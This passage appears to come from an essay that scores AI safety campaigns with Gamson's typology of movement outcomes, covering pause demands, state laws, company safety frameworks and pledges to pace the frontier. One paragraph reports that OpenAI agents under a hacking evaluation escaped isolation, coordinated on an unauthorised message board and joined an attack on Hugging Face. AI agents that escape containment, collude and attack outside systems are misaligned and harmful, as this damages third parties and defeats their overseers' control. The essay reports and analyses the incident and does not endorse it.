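The British case barely qualifies as a full response. In the United States, testing continues, but Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* describes senior Trump administration officials who watch where safety groups get their money and readily dismiss advice they can trace to the field's big funders. If he is right, the government has withdrawn its acceptance of these groups but kept part of what they won, so the American outcome has become what Gamson calls preemption.

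| Demand and antagonist | Acceptance | New advantages | Cell | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause (Future of Life Institute, British government, 2023) | Invited to the summit | None | Co-optation | Moderate |
| Pause treaty (PauseAI, British government and EU) | Meetings with individual legislators | None | Collapse | High on gains, moderate on acceptance |
| Pause or ban (US federal government) | Sponsors in Congress, opposition from the president | None; a bill | Collapse | High |
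| Testing, disclosure and liability rules (US states) | Encode negotiated as a bill sponsor in California | Binding disclosure; audits in Illinois from 2028 | Full response | Moderate |
| Government testing (Britain) | Consultation and recruitment | Voluntary testing | Full response | Low |
| Government testing (United States, since 2025) | Mostly withdrawn | Voluntary testing, narrower remit | Preemption | Low |

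### What else could explain the gains

Public opinion favoured strict rules while the campaigns were still tiny. Campaign for AI Safety (2023) reports a British poll by YouGov and the campaign group Control AI in which 60 percent backed a global ban on AI smarter than humans. Transformer cites a later Ada Lovelace Institute survey in which 72 percent of the British public said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 percent in 2023. Public opinion may well have made legislators receptive, but it doesn't explain why they passed disclosure rules but not a ban, since majorities told pollsters they wanted both.

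Company lobbying explains that difference better. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic endorsed the milder SB 53. In August 2025 investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of political action committees with more than $100 million to spend on candidates who favour the industry. PauseAI says its own resources since 2023 total $600,000. Advocates seem to have raised the expected benefit of a bill in California by making the issue more likely to reach the agenda, and companies then reduced that benefit by weakening the bill's contents. The industry is very unlikely to have put SB 1047 on the agenda, since most of its largest firms were trying to defeat it.

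In July 2026 OpenAI agents, AI systems that act on their own over many steps, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. The independent evaluator METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders's office cited the agents' escape as a reason for the bill and complained that OpenAI had taken nearly two weeks to notice it.

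This fits Goldstone's argument about crises, since the same events seem to have produced both the bill and the movement's growth. Foot reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK within days, after stories about rogue agents and warnings of a 10 percent chance of human extinction by 2030. Miller said that "suddenly last week it has all completely changed", after three years of steady work.

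The crisis account is weaker for SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which Newsom and Hochul signed in 2025, months before the break-in. A crisis also doesn't determine which remedy politicians choose. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their ban, two other members of Congress introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which Common Dreams describes as a plan for voluntary guidelines. The Sanders bill closely resembles the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement, so campaigners may have supplied the remedy even if the agents' actions prompted the bill. Testimony from the bill's drafters would be better evidence of that than the resemblance.

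### Insiders and crowds

Advocates disagree about whether a mass movement would add to these gains or endanger them. Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, argued against one in September 2025. He says that useful AI policy has to keep changing with the technology, and that popular movements can't change their demands without splits and accusations of betrayal. For example, a movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4 would by then have been defending an unworkable demand. He also argues that a mass movement would have no visible measure of progress, because nobody can see the risk of extinction fall, and that causes with more popular appeal, such as jobs or the environment, would take it over.

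Leicht also worries about access. He says legislators treat public concern as a sign of a wider mood and will discount it if they learn that funders cultivated it. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Leicht credits opposition that looked like a genuine grassroots revolt, whose champions included Steve Bannon, the former White House adviser. He also expects opponents to blame respectable organisations for whatever the most extreme protesters do. He prefers narrow groups that speak for a particular constituency, with Encode as his model.

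One argument for building a movement is that what insiders have won is easily undone. Transformer cites the executive order that Trump rescinded and the EU's moves to weaken and delay its AI Act. PauseAI argues that expert proposals fail because politicians have no voters who will reward them for acting, and its sympathetic member of the European Parliament is an example. Confrontational protest can also help moderates. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, found that Insulate Britain's unpopular road blockades drew much more attention to home insulation, and that more moderate groups then won policy changes.

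Events since September 2025 fit Leicht's prediction about drift better than his prediction about access. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists a nurses' union, the Women's March and several climate groups among the partners in the walkout of 20 October 2026, and the march on Downing Street in December was partly about the energy that data centres use. But New York and Illinois enacted their laws while the protests were growing, and more politicians were talking about superintelligence at the end of 2026 than when Leicht wrote. Advocates might have had even more access without the protests.

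Gains won by insiders are not all equally fragile. The American gains that vanished fastest depended on a president, who could cancel them with a signature. SB 53 was also largely the work of insiders, but it has survived so far because it is a statute, which takes a legislature to repeal. The 2025 fight over the moratorium suggests that public anger can stop Congress from overriding state laws. It is much weaker evidence that a movement organised around AI safety could do so, since Leicht thinks PauseAI's part in that fight was small compared with Bannon's.

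## Whether adoption by AI companies is co-optation or success

AI companies have recently come closer than most governments to using the campaigners' language. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that on 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Some campaigners will see the delay as progress and others as co-optation. They could disagree even if they agreed on every fact, because "co-optation" has two meanings.

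### Selznick's meaning and Gamson's

The older meaning of co-optation comes from *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), the sociologist Philip Selznick's study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and promoted farming in the American South. Selznick argued that an organisation co-opts outsiders when it brings them into its leadership or policy-making to avert a threat to its survival. The Authority handed its farm programme to the region's agricultural colleges. These were close to the powerful American Farm Bureau Federation, so the Authority gained allies who might otherwise have fought it.

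People who use the word today tend to remember why the Authority brought the colleges in but forget how much it gave up to do so. The colleges gained real power. They drew the Authority into their quarrels with other New Deal agencies, and it gave up a policy of keeping wide strips of public land around its reservoirs. By Gamson's two criteria, the farm interests won a full response, since they gained both recognition and policy. Selznick distinguished arrangements that share power from those, such as many advisory committees, that share only the responsibility for it. Gamson's co-optation resembles the second kind.

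Gamson's scoring does not depend on motive. If an AI company adopts real safeguards while ignoring the protesters, the outcome is preemption. If it consults or hires its critics but changes nothing, the outcome is co-optation. If it only borrows their vocabulary, the outcome is collapse, although this is probably the case campaigners would most readily call co-optation.

### Protests aimed at companies

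In 2025 the activist Guido Reichstadter spent 30 days on hunger strike against Anthropic, demanding that it pause work on artificial general intelligence until regulation and safety measures were in place. The strike is one of 43 cases in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people challenge AI systems and how institutions respond. The study found no report of any dialogue with Reichstadter.

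Pi and colleagues collected 87 candidate cases from a public database of AI incidents, two earlier academic collections and the press. They kept those in which identifiable people made specific demands of an identifiable institution, and stopped adding cases when new ones no longer revealed new patterns. One researcher coded every case, and two others each checked half. They disagreed about 12 cases, mostly because the first coder had missed a source. Gamson's groups were a random sample, but Pi and colleagues chose well-documented, high-profile disputes, so their study shows how companies and public bodies respond to challenges but not how often challenges succeed.

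It identifies six kinds of response:

- denying responsibility
- denying the harm or playing it down
- restricting who can complain, and where
- defending the algorithm as the right choice
- withholding information
- strategic concession and delay

Strategic concession and delay is the closest to what people usually mean by co-optation. An institution makes exceptions for individuals who complain, changes something minor, or promises a reform and postpones it. For example, Idaho agreed in 2017 to replace a formula that set disabled people's care budgets, and had not finished doing so by 2026.

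Pi and colleagues code outcomes at four levels: relief for individuals, repair or withdrawal of the system, structural change such as a new policy, and minimal or unresolved. They coded both the hunger strike and the 2023 pause letter as "symbolic or no" response and "symbolic or no" outcome. No other case in the set has that response code. If the AI companies are the antagonist, both cases count as collapse in Gamson's terms. But the coding does not measure acceptance, so it could not detect co-optation. If Anthropic had invited Reichstadter in for weekly talks and then changed nothing, his outcome code would have been the same.

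Google employees did much better in 2018, when more than 4,000 of them signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and several resigned. Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. Pi and colleagues suggest that the pause letter fared worse because the harm it warned of had not yet happened and its demand threatened the industry's whole commercial direction. Google could drop one contract without changing its overall business.

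### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a company's published account of which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The closest explicit demand, in the 2023 letter, was for laboratories to write shared safety protocols that independent experts would audit. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

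Each company wrote its own safety policy, and two of them later loosened theirs. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause training if its safety measures could not keep up. Version 3, from February 2026, dropped that unilateral promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, observes that the company can change the document at any time, so everything depends on trust. He thinks the most important commitments are regular risk reports, a safety roadmap, and points at which senior figures can veto a big advance in capabilities.

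The audit part of the demand has had more success. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR received a draft of the company's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, and it indicates where its conclusions rest on evidence the public can't see. No AI company offered this kind of outside scrutiny in 2023. The companies adopted some of what the Future of Life Institute asked for without treating the institute as a party to the decision, so Gamson's category of preemption fits best.

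Pause supporters complained as early as 2023 that these policies did harm by making continued scaling look responsible and a moratorium look extreme. They were alleging co-optation in the everyday sense, but the outcome could still count as preemption in Gamson's typology, because a framework can make a model safer and also make its developer harder to oppose.

### Hiring, and the fate of safety teams

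People worried about AI have worked at the leading laboratories from the start, and founded some of them. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, who compared this to people very worried about climate change founding the three biggest oil companies. Gamson would not have counted such people as challengers; Anthropic's founders, for instance, left OpenAI to start a competitor. A laboratory that hires a safety researcher who never belonged to a protest group has neither included nor co-opted a challenger in Gamson's sense.

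Employees who organise against their own employer are closer to the unions Gamson studied. In June 2024 a group of current and former staff, mostly from OpenAI, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to tolerate open criticism, to stop enforcing agreements that forbid it, and not to retaliate against people who raise the alarm. OpenAI had released most former employees from such agreements the month before, after press reports about them, so the letter can't have caused that change.

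OpenAI's safety teams have not lasted long. In July 2023, OpenAI created a Superalignment team and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. It dissolved the team in May 2024, when both of the team's leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, said that safety had taken a back seat to products, and he soon joined Anthropic.

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reports both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI alleged a "breach of trust", said an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information, and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said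 he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. This was ordinary discipline if OpenAI is right, but if Korbak is right, the company punished a researcher for talking to the people who check its claims, and the 2024 letter has achieved very little. Until more evidence comes out, any score for that demand is weakly supported.

### Governance devices

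Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock, so that people without a financial stake can put the company's mission first. But according to Fortune's October 2026 article on Anthropic's share structure, a single share, held through a company of the seven co-founders, carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else, and the trust's powers can change by amendment. The trust may turn out to be a useful safeguard, but it can't be a win for a challenging group, because the founders designed it and no campaign had demanded it.

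OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, planned a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. In April 2025 a coalition of former employees, academics and charities asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop it. In May, after talks with both offices, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. But OpenAI did not treat all its critics as valid spokesmen. It later subpoenaed Encode, which had also opposed the plan, during its lawsuit with Elon Musk. The outcome looks like preemption, and the attorneys general, who had the legal power to block the deal, probably deserve most of the credit.

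### Statements in favour of slowing down

On 28 July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, that competition kept each company from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet had the means to slow the whole field. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a message in which Anthropic endorsed the statement as a company.

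The request is for the ability to slow down, which is much less than asking for a slowdown. In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), proposing that companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that governments seek a global arrangement. He immediately committed Anthropic to giving evaluators this access. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reports that the heads of other large AI companies added their support.

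He distinguished pacing from what protesters want. He wrote that pacing does not mean halting training, and that the idea of a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", announces the six-week delay, and sets out principles for legislation, including mandatory testing and a speed limit on using AI to improve AI.

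Scientists at rival companies then publicly discussed shared limits. In November, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before later stages of training. He proposed that laboratories each adopt common limits based partly on loss, and not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded on 4 December with Anthropic's own curve. Kaplan welcomed shared measures but warned that loss has drawbacks as a basis for limits. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could presumably stay under a loss limit while making its models much more capable.

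This can fairly be scored against the demand of the Stop the AI Race march, which drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people to Anthropic's office in March 2026. According to Transformer, protests of this kind ask chief executives to commit to a pause if everyone else does too. Pachocki's limits resemble a conditional pause but are only a proposal, and Amodei explicitly rejects a pause. Under strict scoring, the outcome is collapse. It is preemption only if slower training counts as a gain of the kind the protesters sought.

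| Demand and antagonist | Acceptance | New advantages | Cell | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, audited safety protocols (Future of Life Institute, leading companies, 2023) | None visible | Separate frameworks, some outside review | Preemption | Moderate |
| Freedom to warn outsiders (current and former staff, OpenAI, 2024) | No known bargaining | Release from some agreements, before the letter; dismissals in dispute | Preemption or collapse | Low |
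| Nonprofit control (coalition, OpenAI, 2025) | Little; a subpoena for one critic | Control kept | Preemption | Moderate |
| Conditional pause (Stop the AI Race, Anthropic, 2026) | None visible | No commitment; a six-week delay | Collapse, or preemption on a generous reading | Moderate |

### Who gains when a company agrees

Amodei defends working from inside with an argument he calls the Race to the Top. He says that when Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, recruits tell the companies they turned down that the practice was why they chose Anthropic, and those companies then become interested in it. The spread of safety frameworks within eight months fits his account, although the British government was also asking companies for their safety policies at the time. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) replies that Anthropic has to stay near the front for this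 to work, and so pulls its rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as a race towards better safety. Mowshowitz thinks the resulting safety measures are far too weak to justify that.

A harsher criticism is that the warnings are good for business. The AI ethics scholars Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell responded to the 2023 pause letter by arguing that its talk of powerful digital minds exaggerated what the systems could do and drew attention away from the exploitation of workers, the taking of data and the concentration of power. On their view, the companies had little need to co-opt warnings that already suited them. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Trent (2026) says much the same about the September essay, calling existential risk Anthropic's marketing department and the slowdown a moat against competitors.

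The view that fear is a sales technique has some support, since executives did endorse warnings of extinction while selling the product, but it explains the timing poorly. If fear were mainly a sales technique, the companies would have had good reason to call for a slowdown in 2023, yet most of them waited three years. The timing better fits the two reasons Amodei gives for changing his mind: AI had begun to speed up AI development, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the break-in had forced his company to pause its own training. Pressure from staff may also have helped, since Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned with a public warning days before the September essay. On this account, protesters get little of the credit, though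 they had kept the idea of a slowdown in circulation when almost nobody in the industry wanted it.

### Tests that could separate success from co-optation

An obvious test of a concession is how much the company gives up. Amodei calls the six-week delay very substantial, since American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Both could be right, as a delay can set a company back against its competitors and do little for anyone else. Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a pause, sees more value in Anthropic's less publicised promise to experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses a new model to help build the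 next one. He estimates that if the company kept this up throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four. His figures come from a model with wide uncertainty.

Investors don't seem to have minded the announcement. ABC News reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day, though a single day's price can move for many reasons. It also reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, which makes six weeks seem even smaller.

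Outside enforcement is harder for a company to fake than a costly concession. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, one person asked how anyone could know that the pause was not "safety-washing", since the company might have finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage anyway. Another replied that somebody inside would blow the whistle. That depends on employees being confident that they can speak, so the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals matters to more people than the three who lost their jobs. Embedded evaluators could check a training schedule directly, but they could not order a company to keep to it. Amodei himself now wants the government to have the power to block training.

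A company can also easily withdraw promises it makes alone. In February 2025, less than seven years after the Maven petition, Google removed its pledge not to build AI for weapons, and it didn't need approval from a court or regulator. Anthropic could shorten its delay just as freely, although Amodei has said he will extend it if safety work falls short. A state law that makes a company follow its own published framework helps a little, but the company can still rewrite the framework.

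If adoption is working as co-optation in the everyday sense, campaigners should soften their demands or draw smaller crowds. There was some sign of this in 2023, when many people in AI safety endorsed the companies' frameworks more loudly than they endorsed a halt. But since the companies began to talk about pacing, protests have grown, and Lifland welcomed parts of Amodei's essay while repeating that the best course is to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate with China. A shrinking movement would point to co-optation only if the safeguards had stopped improving too, because people also stop marching when they have won.
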